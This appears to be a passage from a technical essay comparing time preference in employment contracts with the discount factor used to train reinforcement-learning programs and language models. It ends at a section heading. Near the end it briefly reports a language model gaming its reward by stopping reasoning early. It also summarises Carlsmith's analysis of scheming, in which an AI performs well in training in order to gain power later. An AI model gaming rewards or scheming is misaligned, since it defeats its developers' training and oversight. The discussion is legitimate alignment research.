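Firms can combine a bonus that employees trust them to pay with one that a court can enforce, but the enforceable bonus has to depend on something measurable, which employees can game. Sears, for example, paid auto mechanics commissions on the profits from repairs that customers authorised, and the mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary ones. Baker and colleagues model the problem with a measure that responds too strongly to effort on some days and too weakly on others. If v is the variance of that response, the best bonus based on the measure alone is 1/(1+v) of the value of a success, so a measure with v = 1 supports half the bonus that a perfect measure (v = 0) would.

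A better measure can also destroy trust, because a firm that could run profitably on the measure alone loses little by breaking its promise. With a discount rate of 8% and the same costs as before, the firm can't sustain any trusted bonus when v is below about 0.92. Between 0.92 and about 3.17, improving the measure reduces the trusted bonus. Above 3.17, the measure is too poor to use alone, so the firm would have to shut down if it lost its workers' trust. In that range, improving the measure makes the relationship more valuable and allows a larger trusted bonus.

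An agent's savings can also weaken a relational contract, because the threat of lower pay matters less to someone who has savings. Dilmé and Garrett (2023), in *Relational Contracts*, study an employer and employee who aren't patient enough to sustain the best level of effort in every period. If the employer can't see the employee's savings, the relationship eventually deteriorates. Such an employer could know the employee's δ exactly and still not know how strongly the contract motivates him.

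### Agents who are less patient than their principals

When the two parties have different discount factors, the condition for a relational contract becomes

$$c\leq\frac{\delta_A}{1-\delta_A}\,u+\frac{\delta_P}{1-\delta_P}\,\pi,$$

where A stands for the agent and P for the principal. Take the earlier example, with a cost of 4 and a surplus of 1, and suppose the agent's δ is 0.7 and the principal's is 0.9. If the agent gets the whole surplus, the right-hand side is only 2.33 and the agreement fails. If the principal gets it, the right-hand side is 9. She can then promise a bonus of 4 at the end of each period, and the agent can trust her to pay it because she has so much to lose. The principal can't make the agent more patient, but with prompt bonuses she can make the contract rely on her own patience.

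Prompt bonuses work only if the principal can judge the agent's work promptly and the agent can't profit by leaving with money he has already received. Otherwise the contract has to delay some of his rewards, which he values less than the principal does. If the principal's δ is 0.95 and the agent's is 0.9, a promise of $100 next year costs the principal $95 today but is worth only $90 to the agent. Both would prefer a payment of $92 now, but once the agent has the money, the principal can no longer motivate him by threatening to withhold it.

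In *Impatience versus Incentives*, Opp and Zhu (2015) show that the best long-term contracts with an impatient agent generally oscillate, favouring the principal for a time and then the agent, even though nothing in the environment is random. An earlier version, Zhu and Opp's *Impatience vs. incentives* (2014), explains why. Differences in patience are a reason to give the more patient party more of the gains in the long run, while the need for incentives is a reason to give the agent more of the later gains. If the agent is the less patient party, these two aims conflict, and when the conflict is strong the contract alternates between them. *Dynamic Relational Contracts* traces the tension in a 2013 version of the model to the agent's ability to abscond with part of what the principal pays him.

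Such a contract can favour the agent for a stretch because both parties planned it that way at the start. An outsider who watched the contract for a few years could easily mistake that stretch for generosity or a change in bargaining power.

### Short-termism among managers

A contract can also make a patient agent act impatiently. In Jeremy Stein's 1989 model, a manager cares about today's share price because she will soon have to sell some of her shares. She can raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount later. Suppose investors expect every manager to add 1 to this year's earnings at a cost of 1.2 next year. They interpret reported earnings of 11 as true earnings of 10. If a manager with true earnings of 10 reports them accurately, investors assume she really earned 9. She therefore inflates her earnings too, and the firm loses 0.2 even though investors aren't misled.

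This manager could have a δ of 0.99. She neglects next year's loss because she will have sold her shares by then, so an observer who estimated δ from her decisions would get a number far below the actual one. The remedy also differs from the one for true impatience, since delaying the date when she can sell would change her behaviour without a larger bonus.

In a 2005 survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 78% of executives said they would sacrifice long-term value to meet earnings targets. Executives may not act as they say they would, so researchers have also looked at spending on research and development (R&D), which lowers profits now and pays off later.

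The early work looked at chief executives close to leaving. Dechow and Sloan (1991), in *Executive incentives and the horizon problem*, found that chief executives tended to cut R&D towards the end of their tenure. *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?* began from the same hypothesis but found that spending on R&D and advertising tended to be highest in a chief executive's final years. Poor performance may also explain cuts before a departure, since a firm that is doing badly may both reduce its R&D and replace its chief executive.

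*R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* raises the theoretical objection that moral hazard depends on a hidden action, but firms publish their R&D spending, so a board can see a cut and respond to it. It cites a 2004 study by Cheng, which found that pay committees deter opportunistic cuts by adjusting a chief executive's contract as retirement approaches. If many boards do this, other studies could find no cuts even though chief executives are tempted to make them.

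Later researchers looked at vesting, the point at which an executive may sell shares or use options granted earlier. *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2013) covers 2,047 American firms between 2006 and 2010. Most grants vest after three to five years, so the amount vesting in a given year depends mainly on old decisions, and the executive knows it in advance. R&D relative to assets grew by 0.11 percentage points less in years at the upper quartile of newly vesting equity than in years at the lower quartile. The difference is 37% of the average growth, but only about $1 million a year for an average firm, or 2% of the average ratio of R&D to assets.

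Boards might have scheduled the equity to vest in years when they expected fewer good investments, in which case vesting wouldn't have caused the cuts. Edmans and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out. But they found that firms with more newly vesting equity were more likely to meet analysts' earnings forecasts or beat them narrowly, and no more likely to beat them by a wide margin. A shortage of good investments wouldn't explain that pattern, while a manager trying to support the share price would have reason to raise earnings just enough to meet the forecast. Investors also reacted less favourably to earnings announcements from these firms, as Stein's model would predict.

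An accounting standard adopted in 2004, FAS 123-R, allowed a more direct test. It required firms to count the cost of stock options as an expense, including unvested options they had already granted. Firms could avoid the charge on old options by letting them vest before the deadline. *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, by Ladika and Sautner, reports that 723 firms did so, which reduced their chief executives' incentives from unvested equity by 78%. According to Edmans and colleagues, the accelerated vesting led to lower capital spending. The firms chose whether to accelerate, so they may have differed from firms that didn't, but the rule gave them a motive unrelated to their investment plans. The accounting change is unlikely to have altered the executives' time preferences, so this is fairly good evidence that vesting dates can shorten a manager's horizon.

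Longer vesting postpones the problem but may not remove it. *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short‐Termism* derives the best contract for a manager who can manipulate performance. The contract defers pay, but the manager can't wait forever, so her incentives vest at an increasing rate over her tenure. This makes her pay very sensitive to short-term results in her last years, when she manipulates most. In this model, the firm accepts some short-termism near retirement even under the best available contract, so evidence of it wouldn't show that a board had made a mistake.

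### Assumptions about the agent

The deferred bonus deters a manager from gaming only if, before she acts, she knows the bonus exists, estimates the chance of discovery, and compares a loss in five years with a gain today. If she does, the bonus can work before anyone has lost one. An agent who responded only to pay already received would have to lose some bonuses first, and the five-year delay would make it hard for him to tell which action had cost him the money. The deferred bonus depends on foresight, whereas a developer who worries about gaming by a trained program may try to keep it from pursuing distant rewards at all.

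The models also assume that the agent discounts every delay at the same δ. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan tested this assumption in a year-long field experiment with full-time data-entry workers. They assigned paydays at random and found that workers put in more effort as payday approached. With an annual δ of 0.9, a payment one week away keeps 99.8% of its weight, so a constant δ of that size predicts almost no change in effort. Some workers also chose contracts that penalised low output and paid nothing extra for high output. Such a contract can never pay more than the ordinary one but, like the MIT students' early deadlines, it can help someone who expects to slack off later. Output rose among the workers who chose it.

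Present bias also changes the size of a deferred bonus. If the manager has a β of 0.8 in the β-δ model and discovery is certain, the condition becomes $\beta\delta^n B\geq g$. With a δ of 0.9 and a five-year delay, the bonus needed to deter $10,000 of gaming rises from $16,900 to $21,200. If she could commit herself a year before the opportunity arose, the $16,900 bonus would be enough, because β would then reduce the gain and the bonus equally. The experiment suggests that some workers would accept such a commitment.

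The calculations above also assume that δ is the same for every contract the principal offers. They use one δ for bonuses due in one year and in six, and for both $16,900 and $59,500. People in Thaler's experiment discounted much less per year over ten years than over one, so an employer who measured patience over one year and used the result to set a ten-year bonus could offer far too much. In Becker and Mulligan's model, a large future reward also gives a person a reason to become more patient, so the bonus could raise the δ that the employer used to calculate it.

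## The discount as a setting of the training algorithm

An employer has to work around δ, but a designer who trains a program can choose γ and retrain with another value if the results are poor. The formulas that adjust the program as it learns use the chosen value.

### Where γ enters the updates

In Q-learning, the program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. It estimates the discounted return from taking that action now and the best available actions afterwards. After each step, the algorithm computes a target,

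$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where r is the reward that followed the action, s′ is the next state, and the maximum picks out the action with the highest estimate there. The algorithm then moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards the target.

Suppose the program in Rawat's bus-engine example has just replaced a high-mileage engine, at a cost of 0.5. Its current estimate of that action's value is 3, and its highest estimate for any action with a low-mileage engine is 5. With γ = 0.9, the target is −0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 4, so the program raises its estimate for replacing the engine. With γ = 0.5, the same experience gives a target of 2, so the program lowers that estimate.

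Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy π gives each action a probability that depends on parameters θ, and the algorithm raises the probability of actions that high returns follow. If $G_t$ is the discounted return from step t of an episode onwards, the algorithm changes θ in proportion to

$$\gamma^t\,G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The last factor is the direction in which θ must move to make the action more likely. γ appears both in $G_t$, where it reduces the weight of rewards that arrive long after the action, and in $\gamma^t$, where it reduces the weight of actions taken late in the episode.

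Actor-critic methods combine a policy (the actor) with a learned estimate V of how much each state is worth (the critic). They replace $G_t$ with the advantage, which in its simplest form is

$$r+\gamma V(s')-V(s).$$

The advantage measures how much better a step turned out than the critic had estimated. Suppose the bus program never replaces engines, and its critic has the correct values for that policy. If the program tries replacing a high-mileage engine, the advantage is +0.61 with γ = 0.9 and −0.17 with γ = 0.5, so training makes replacement more likely in the first case and less likely in the second.

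### Training with one discount and scoring with another

Researchers often score trained programs without a discount. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, describes this practice for Atari games, a standard test in the field. Researchers report the average undiscounted score per episode, although most of the programs were trained to maximise a different quantity. Castro thinks this may be desirable because it gives programs trained with different discounts a common test, but he asks researchers to state both the training and the evaluation discount. In Atari training, researchers also usually clip every reward to between −1 and 1, so a reward of 1,000 points counts the same as a reward of 1 point.

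The two discounts can differ widely. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of simulated robots, which researchers commonly train with γ = 0.99 and evaluate over 1,000 steps. With that γ, the effective horizon is only 100 steps, and a reward on the last step has a weight of about 0.00004 at the start of the episode. A γ of 0.999 would raise that weight to 0.37 and match the evaluation much better, but Tang and colleagues report that simply raising γ "rarely works well in practice".

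A mismatch can be harmless. In the bus problem, a designer who cares about the distant future could train with a discount factor of 0.65 and still get the right policy. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) cites a general result called Blackwell optimality. In any problem with finitely many states and actions, the best policy stays the same for all discount factors between some threshold and 1. The threshold can be very close to 1 if important rewards arrive late, and a designer rarely knows where it is.

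### Noise and errors in the estimates

One reason to train with a lower γ is that distant rewards add noise. Suppose every reward includes independent random noise with a variance of 1. The variance of the discounted return is then

$$1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^2},$$

which is 5.3 for γ = 0.9 and 50 for γ = 0.99. Without discounting, the variance over 1,000 steps is 1,000. The number of trials needed to detect a given difference between two actions grows in proportion to the variance. If one action earns slightly more at once, finding this out takes about 190 times as many trials without discounting as it does with γ = 0.9. The disadvantage is that at 0.9 a reward 50 steps away has a weight of only 0.005, so training barely reinforces the actions that lead to it.

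A high γ also magnifies errors in the program's estimates. Q-learning computes the target for each estimate partly from another estimate, which is called bootstrapping. If every target is too high by a further b, the errors build up to b/(1−γ), by the same arithmetic that gives the effective horizon. The total is 10b when γ is 0.9 and 100b when γ is 0.99. Q-learning is prone to such errors because the maximum in its target tends to select actions whose values the program has overestimated.

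Zhang and colleagues tested how much these effects matter, using simulated robots and an actor-critic algorithm called PPO. They scored each program by its undiscounted reward, so in theory the critic should have used a discount factor of 1. They tried 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1, with 30 runs each. The best value was always below 1, and using 1 usually reduced performance. They left out a common addition to PPO that has a second setting much like γ, which makes it easier to attribute the difference to γ.

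Noise was only part of the explanation. When Zhang and colleagues trained the critic on one-step targets, which contain less noise than the sum of all later rewards, performance at a discount of 1 improved in four tasks, but discounts below 1 still worked better. They then gave the critic extra samples of what could happen next from each state. If the critic's estimates are good, averaging over more samples should improve performance, or at least not reduce it. This was roughly true with a discount of 0.99, but with a discount of 1 performance fell sharply in four of the six tasks. Zhang and colleagues infer that at 1 the critic generalised less well to states it hadn't been trained on. It may be harder for a neural network to learn what a state is worth over a very long horizon.

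Tang and colleagues mention that a high γ may also bring the values of different actions so close together that small errors change which one looks best. Their method trains with a low γ and adds corrections that bring the estimates closer to those for a higher γ. With a training γ of 0.99 and a target of 0.999, each correction reduces the maximum possible error by 10%. In a test problem with ten states, the error shrank steadily when they calculated the corrections exactly. When they estimated the corrections from ten sampled runs, the error fell at first and later rose slightly, because each correction also added noise.

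### Limited data

A shorter horizon can also help when the program has too little data about its environment. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied programs that estimate a model of their environment from data and then compute the best policy for that model. Planning over a shorter horizon than the true one can improve the policy when the model is estimated, although it can only make the policy worse when the model is exact.

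For example, suppose action A gives a reward of 1 immediately. Action B gives nothing now, but with probability p it leads to a reward of 1 in every later period. B is worth $p\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 9p with γ = 0.9 and 4p with γ = 0.8. If the evaluation discount is 0.9 and the true value of p is 0.05, B is worth 0.45, so A is the better choice.

The program estimates p from only five tries of B. If B succeeded once, the estimate is 0.2. Planning with a discount factor of 0.9, the program calculates B's value as 1.8 and wrongly chooses B. Planning with 0.8, it calculates B's value as 0.8 and correctly chooses A. Over many repetitions, planning with 0.9 leads to the wrong choice 23% of the time and planning with 0.8 only 2% of the time.

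The lower discount factor would do worse if p were really 0.2. B would then be the right choice, and the program would miss it about 74% of the time when planning with 0.8, compared with 33% with 0.9. With enough data, the program would estimate p accurately, and 0.9 would do at least as well as 0.8 in both cases.

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit as protection against overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in a small sample. They show that the planning horizon controls the complexity of the set of policies that the program can choose from. At γ = 0, the best policy always takes the largest immediate reward, so mistakes about which states follow which actions can't affect it. As γ rises, more policies could be best under some model of the environment, so errors in the data can lead the program to a bad policy in more ways.

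Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, made the connection with overfitting more exact. Statisticians often prevent overfitting by regularization, which adds a penalty for extreme estimates. Amit and colleagues proved that for a standard method of learning state values, lowering the discount from the evaluation discount $\gamma_e$ to γ is equivalent to keeping $\gamma_e$ and adding the penalty

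$$\frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{2\gamma}\,V(s)^2,$$

provided the designer also multiplies the rewards by $\gamma_e/\gamma$ and the learning rate by $\gamma/\gamma_e$.

The proof is short. Each update with the lower discount is proportional to $r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$. Multiplying by $\gamma_e/\gamma$ gives

$$\frac{\gamma_e}{\gamma}r+\gamma_eV(s')-\frac{\gamma_e}{\gamma}V(s).$$

The multiplied update has the higher discount and the rescaled reward, but it subtracts $(\gamma_e/\gamma)V(s)$ instead of $V(s)$. The extra amount, $(\gamma_e/\gamma-1)V(s)$, is exactly the pull towards zero that the penalty produces. The change in learning rate reverses the multiplication. With $\gamma_e = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalty is 0.05 times the square of the estimated value.

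They tested the effect on 1,000 randomly generated grid worlds of 16 squares each, estimating values at a discount of 0.99 from a limited number of recorded moves. When data were scarce, a lower training discount substantially reduced the error, and an ordinary penalty on large parameters reduced it by a similar amount. The lower discount helped most when the data covered the squares evenly. This fits the proof, because the penalty created by a lower discount applies only when the program visits a state, so it has little effect on rarely visited states. A lower discount also helped more when the program moved around the grid slowly, since a short recording then represents the whole grid less well.

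In these experiments, the designer could get the same estimates by setting γ below 0.99 or by keeping it at 0.99 and penalising large values. Choosing the lower γ is therefore not a judgement that later rewards matter less.

### Changing γ during training

If a low γ makes learning more stable and a high γ matches the evaluation better, a designer can start with a low γ and raise it during training. François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on Atari games with a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. They reduced 1−γ by 2% every 250,000 steps until γ reached 0.99 at 20 million steps. This schedule implies that γ started at about 0.95, so the effective horizon grew from about 20 steps to 100. The table gives the average scores from five runs at 20 million steps.

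| Game | γ fixed at 0.99 | γ raised to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-bert | 7,960 | 13,031 |
| Seaquest | 4,072 | 6,095 |
| Enduro | 846 | 996 |
| Beam Rider | 8,699 | 9,741 |
| Breakout | 363 | 356 |

The increase for Seaquest is less convincing than the averages suggest, because only two of the five runs with a rising γ scored over 11,000. The other three scored about 2,600, below every run with a fixed γ. By 50 million steps, the rising γ had an advantage in only three of six games. It did better in all six when François-Lavet and colleagues also reduced the learning rate over time. Letting γ rise beyond 0.99 caused severe overestimation of values and much lower scores in the games they used to illustrate the effect.

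The designers took the idea partly from experiments in which children become better at waiting for a larger reward between the ages of about three and five. But they raised γ on a timetable, and could have lowered it again, so the program didn't become more patient through experience as a child might.

In 2018, Xu, van Hasselt and Silver replaced the timetable with a method that adjusts γ automatically. It updates the policy using the current γ, uses new data to estimate how a small change in γ would have affected the result, and moves γ in the direction that improves the result. The designer still has to choose how to measure the result, and that measure has its own discount factor.

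### The missing weight in policy-gradient code

In the policy-gradient formula, the factor $\gamma^t$ gives less weight to actions taken later in an episode. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an action on step 500 has a weight of 0.007. Most published code leaves this factor out, so it weights every action equally, but it still discounts later rewards when computing each action's return.

The correct weights are usually left out because, as Tang and colleagues explain, a program that runs for 1,000 steps would otherwise learn almost nothing from the later steps, even though they count fully in the undiscounted score. But the shortened formula is no longer the gradient of the discounted return, the direction in which that return rises fastest. This raises the question of whether it is the gradient of some other quantity.

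Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, found that several popular algorithms had this bias and argued that the bias made them better suited to maximising average reward per step. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that in episodic tasks the shortened formula need not be the gradient of any function.

The proof uses a task with two decisions. With probability p the program continues after the first decision, and with probability q it then chooses the action that earns a reward of 1. A separate parameter controls each probability. The expected return is pq without discounting and γpq with it. Let p′ and q′ be the rates at which p and q rise with their parameters.

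| Formula | Change to the first parameter | Change to the second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the undiscounted return | p′q | pq′ |
| Gradient of the discounted return | γp′q | γpq′ |
| Formula without $\gamma^t$ | γp′q | pq′ |

The last row combines parts of the two gradients above it. In the gradient of any smooth function, the derivative of the first entry with respect to the second parameter must equal the derivative of the second entry with respect to the first parameter. Here those derivatives are γp′q′ and p′q′, which differ whenever γ is below 1, so this formula cannot be the gradient of any single smooth function.

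The flaw is harmless in this task because both changes still increase the chance of the reward. Nota and Thomas constructed another task where the flaw leads to the worst possible policy. In that task, a program chooses between actions A and B twice and has to use the same probabilities both times, as it would if it couldn't tell the two situations apart.

| Reward | If it chooses A | If it chooses B |
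|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the first decision | +1 | −1 |
| Immediately after the second decision | −2 | +2 |
| Later, as a result of the second decision | +100 | −100 |

Always choosing A earns 99, and always choosing B loses 99. Nota and Thomas trained with γ = 0, the setting a developer might use to keep a program from pursuing distant rewards. With $\gamma^t$, only the first decision counts, and training leads to A. Without it, B's immediate advantage of 4 on the second decision outweighs A's advantage of 2 on the first, so training leads to B, the worst policy with or without discounting. They write that similar examples exist for γ = 0.99 or higher when the task is long.

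*Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) explains that the problem arises because the shortened formula accounts for how a policy change affects the value of each state but doesn't properly account for how it changes which states the program reaches.

Nota and Thomas also reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library. All eight omitted the weight, and only one of the original papers acknowledged it. The proof doesn't necessarily apply to all eight, because some reuse old data or add other terms to the update. PPO repeatedly improves a temporary objective based on a fixed batch of data. The update for each batch can be a gradient of that objective, even if no single objective covers the whole of training.

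Restoring the weight doesn't reliably help either. *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (2023) notes that the restored weight can perform worse than the biased version, and proposes a different correction. Zhang and colleagues found that the correct weights performed better in tasks designed so that the reward changed sign partway through an episode, which made learning from the late steps misleading for the early ones. In ordinary tasks, learning from the late steps may improve performance in the early ones, which would help explain why the shortened formula works. Nota and Thomas still consider the reason for its success an open question, especially in tasks with episodes.

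Even if we know the code and the value of the discount factor γ, we can't assume that training maximised a sum of rewards discounted at γ. By contrast, an economist who specifies a manager's discount factor δ also specifies the objective the manager is assumed to maximise.

### Discounting in language-model training

A language model produces its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often train these models with a single reward at the end, for instance 1 for a correct answer. They usually do not discount within a response, so γ = 1. With γ = 0.99, the first token of a 2,000-token response would receive a return of about two billionths of the reward, and training would hardly affect how the response begins.

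Some researchers discount deliberately to make responses shorter. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Ayoub and colleagues, does this with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If γ is 0.9999 per token, for example, a reward of 1 for a correct answer is worth 0.90 at the start of the response if the answer comes after 1,000 tokens, and 0.37 if it comes after 10,000. Researchers may use such a discount to save computation rather than because of any view about how the model should value time.

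The effect of discounting here also depends on whether the code multiplies each token's update by $\gamma^t$. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives T tokens after the start, so the return at token t is $\gamma^{T-t}$. If the code includes $\gamma^t$, every token's update contains $\gamma^t\gamma^{T-t}=\gamma^T$, so discounting is the same as multiplying the final reward by a penalty for length. If the code omits it, tokens near the end receive almost the full reward and tokens near the beginning receive much less.

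A developer can also write such a penalty into the reward and leave γ alone. *InftyThink+* (2026) trains a model that reasons in several rounds, and multiplies its reward by a number that falls as the model uses more rounds. The paper compares three formulas for that number. With a budget of ten rounds, a correct answer in the fifth would keep 84%, 60% or 51% of its reward, depending on the formula. A wrong answer earns nothing, however early it comes. The paper still reports evidence that the model raised its reward partly by stopping too soon rather than by reasoning more effectively. This mild form of gaming arose from a preference for speed that the developer had put into the reward.

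### The discount as part of the task

The case for treating γ as only a setting is weaker when the task gives a reason to discount, as the risk of bankruptcy did for the manager's bonus. If a machine has a 2% chance of breaking down for good after each step, a discount of 0.98 accounts for that risk, and a designer who replaced it with 1 would be describing a machine that never breaks down.

Martha White's 2017 formalism for reinforcement learning makes the discount part of the task. The discount can differ for each transition from one state to another, and a discount of 0 marks the end of an episode. In a maze, the designer can set it to 1 for every move inside and 0 for the move through the exit. Changing these values would change the task, because they determine where it ends.

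Pitis supports a slightly more general version of the standard model by starting, as Koopmans did, from axioms about rational preference. In the resulting formula, the value of an action is its reward plus a discount times the expected value of what follows. The discount can depend on the state and the action, and it can sometimes exceed 1, as long as there is discounting in the long run. The axioms don't imply a fixed γ, so they don't justify the standard model itself.

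Pitis illustrates the problem with an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down a level but can't climb back up. Pitis also assigns values to several routes that include jumps, and these values don't seem irrational. But no model with one state for each path and a fixed γ below 1 can reproduce all the values. With γ = 0.9, the values of the other routes would make the low path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order.

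This is a serious objection to treating the discount as a mere convenience, since a poor choice can misrepresent what the designer wants. But it doesn't rule out a separate training discount. Pitis shows that a model with a fixed γ can still give the correct value for the best policy, even though it may give the wrong value for worse ones. If the task calls for a discount of 0.99, a designer with little data may still do better by training at 0.9, as the results of Jiang and Amit suggest. The evaluation discount of 0.99 is then part of the task, while 0.9 is a training setting.

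The preferences in Pitis's framework also come from the designer, who decides what the program should do. They would correspond to the principal's preferences in a contract. A discount derived from them reflects how much weight the designer wants future rewards to have, but the trained program may weight those rewards differently.

| | Preference discount (δ) | Training discount (γ) |
|---|---|---|
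| Who sets it | No one chooses it in the standard model; an economist assumes or estimates it | The designer, or a procedure that the designer sets up |
| When it acts | Whenever the agent compares payoffs at different dates | When the algorithm computes an update; it plays no direct part once the operator freezes the policy |
| What changing it alters | The agent's choices under an unchanged contract | The training signal, and possibly the policy that results |
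| How an outsider observes it | By inference from choices, given assumptions about utility | By reading the training code or its settings |

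## Whether a trained policy inherits the discount it was trained with

A trained policy inherits γ if it chooses between earlier and later payoffs as an agent with δ = γ would, both in situations from its training and in new ones.

There is a short argument that it need not:

1. The updates depend only on what the program does in training and on the rewards that follow.
2. Two policies that make the same choices in every situation that arises in training earn the same rewards there, so the updates favour neither.
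3. Two such policies can still weigh the future differently in other situations.

If all three premises hold, γ doesn't determine how the finished policy discounts the future outside its training.

Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* applies similar reasoning to AI systems' motivations. Training favours internal patterns that produce behaviour that gets them reinforced, so several quite different motivations can fit the same training. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that systems that behave almost identically in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment.

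Equal rewards don't make the two policies equally likely to result from training, though. Training may reach one more easily from the network's starting point, or one may be simpler for the network to represent. So the argument is compatible with most trained programs behaving as if they discounted future rewards by γ.

### One delay in training and another in use

Suppose a program in training repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 three steps later. Waiting is worth $2\gamma^3$, which is more than 1 if γ is above $(1/2)^{1/3}$, or about 0.794. Training with a γ of 0.8 or 0.99 should therefore lead to the same policy of waiting.

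After training, the operator puts the program in a situation where the 2 arrives after ten steps. The threshold is now $(1/2)^{1/10}$, or about 0.933, which lies between the two training discounts.

| Delay before the 2 arrives | Discount factor above which waiting is better | Value of waiting at 0.8 | Value of waiting at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.794 | 1.02 | 1.94 |
| 10 steps | 0.933 | 0.21 | 1.81 |
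| 100 steps | 0.993 | Almost 0 | 0.73 |

An agent with a δ of 0.8 would take the reward of 1, while an agent with a δ of 0.99 would wait. But no update in either program's training depended on a ten-step delay. Either program may have learned to pick the larger reward however late it comes, or to wait at most three steps. Both rules earn the highest possible return in training with either discount. The program trained at 0.8 might therefore wait ten steps while the one trained at 0.99 takes the 1, the reverse of what their training discounts suggest.

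### How much of γ the best policy preserves

The two training discounts lead to the same policy in the three-step task because they lie on the same side of the task's threshold. Blackwell optimality generalises this, because a Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal for every discount factor from some threshold up to 1.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, outline a proof that every problem with finitely many states and actions has such a policy, which David Blackwell first showed in 1962. The proof also explains why γ leaves so little trace. We need only consider policies that assign one action to each state, and there are finitely many of these (four in the bus-engine problem). The values v of the states under any one policy satisfy

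$$v=r+\gamma Pv,$$

where r lists the rewards and P the transition probabilities under that policy. Solving these equations gives each value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between the values of two policies is then also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many discount factors. The ranking of the two policies can change only at those points. Above the highest such point for any pair of policies and any state, no ranking changes, so whichever policy is best there remains best all the way up to 1.

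The same reasoning applies below that point. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states that the range of γ from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, and that the set of best policies stays the same throughout each. The bus-engine problem has two such intervals, which meet at the threshold of about 0.61 found earlier. Someone who sees a perfectly trained program replace high-mileage engines therefore learns only that γ was at least about 0.61.

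*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes environments in which taking the largest immediate reward is optimal for every reward function and every discount factor. An example is a program that chooses which advertisement to show each visitor to a website, when its choice has no effect on who visits next. The best policy is to show each visitor the advertisement with the highest expected reward, so training with a discount factor of 0 or 0.99 should produce the same behaviour. That behaviour could not carry the discount over to a setting where choices do have later effects, because it does not depend on the discount.

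Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest threshold above which every policy that is optimal for the chosen γ is also Blackwell optimal. They derive an upper bound on it when all rewards and probabilities are rational numbers. The threshold and 1 are both roots of a certain polynomial, and two different roots of a polynomial can't be arbitrarily close together. But *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) points out that the known upper bounds may be exponentially close to 1. The true threshold may be much lower, so a designer often can't tell from these bounds whether 0.99 and 0.999 lead to the same policy.

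Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, calls any γ below the Blackwell threshold "myopic", a word researchers usually reserve for γ = 0. Whether a given γ is myopic in this sense depends on the task. Suppose a program can stay where it is and receive a small reward ε at every step, or walk H steps to a place where it receives 1 at every step. Staying is better only if $\varepsilon>\gamma^H$. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the best policy makes a walk of 43 steps but not one of 44, so 0.9 is myopic only for the longer walk.

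γ can still have a visible effect on the task used in training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* aims for Blackwell-optimal language models, because a γ just below 1 favours the shortest response among those that are most often correct. How close to 1 it must be depends on what the extra length buys. If a 1,000-token response is right 90% of the time and a 2,000-token response 95% of the time, the longer one has the higher expected return only if $0.95\gamma^{1000}>0.9$, which requires a γ above 0.999946. A model trained this way would owe its brevity to γ. But its brevity concerns tokens, and leaves open whether the model would recommend $100 today over $110 next month, a kind of choice that researchers have studied separately.

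### The incentivized episode

γ is also only one of the things that determine which consequences can influence the updates. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls the span of those consequences the incentivized episode. If a program acts on Monday and an update on Friday depends on what its action caused in between, the incentivized episode includes those four days. A training run that ends after six months can't have an incentivized episode longer than six months, because no update can depend on what happens later.

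Carlsmith distinguishes the incentivized episode from the intuitive episode, which is the natural-seeming unit a designer chooses to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The two can have different lengths. For the simulated robots described earlier, the intuitive episode is a run of 1,000 steps. If γ is 0, and nothing else in training connects the steps, the incentivized episode is a single step. If γ is 0.99, it is the whole run, although a reward on the last step barely affects the update for the first.

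He asks whether an AI system might perform well in training as a way of gaining power later, which he calls scheming. He estimates a probability of about 25% that a system will scheme if it is goal-directed, aware of its situation, somewhat better than human-level, and trained with ordinary methods on varied, long tasks. Scheming requires a goal that extends past the incentivized episode, so his question overlaps with whether a policy inherits its training discount. But scheming is a much narrower possibility, since a trading program could wait longer than its γ implies without any plan to gain power.

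A policy can end up more far-sighted than γ suggests because the reward already contains predictions about the future, because another layer of selection lengthens the incentivized episode, or because the policy generalises beyond what it was rewarded for.

### Rewards that contain the future

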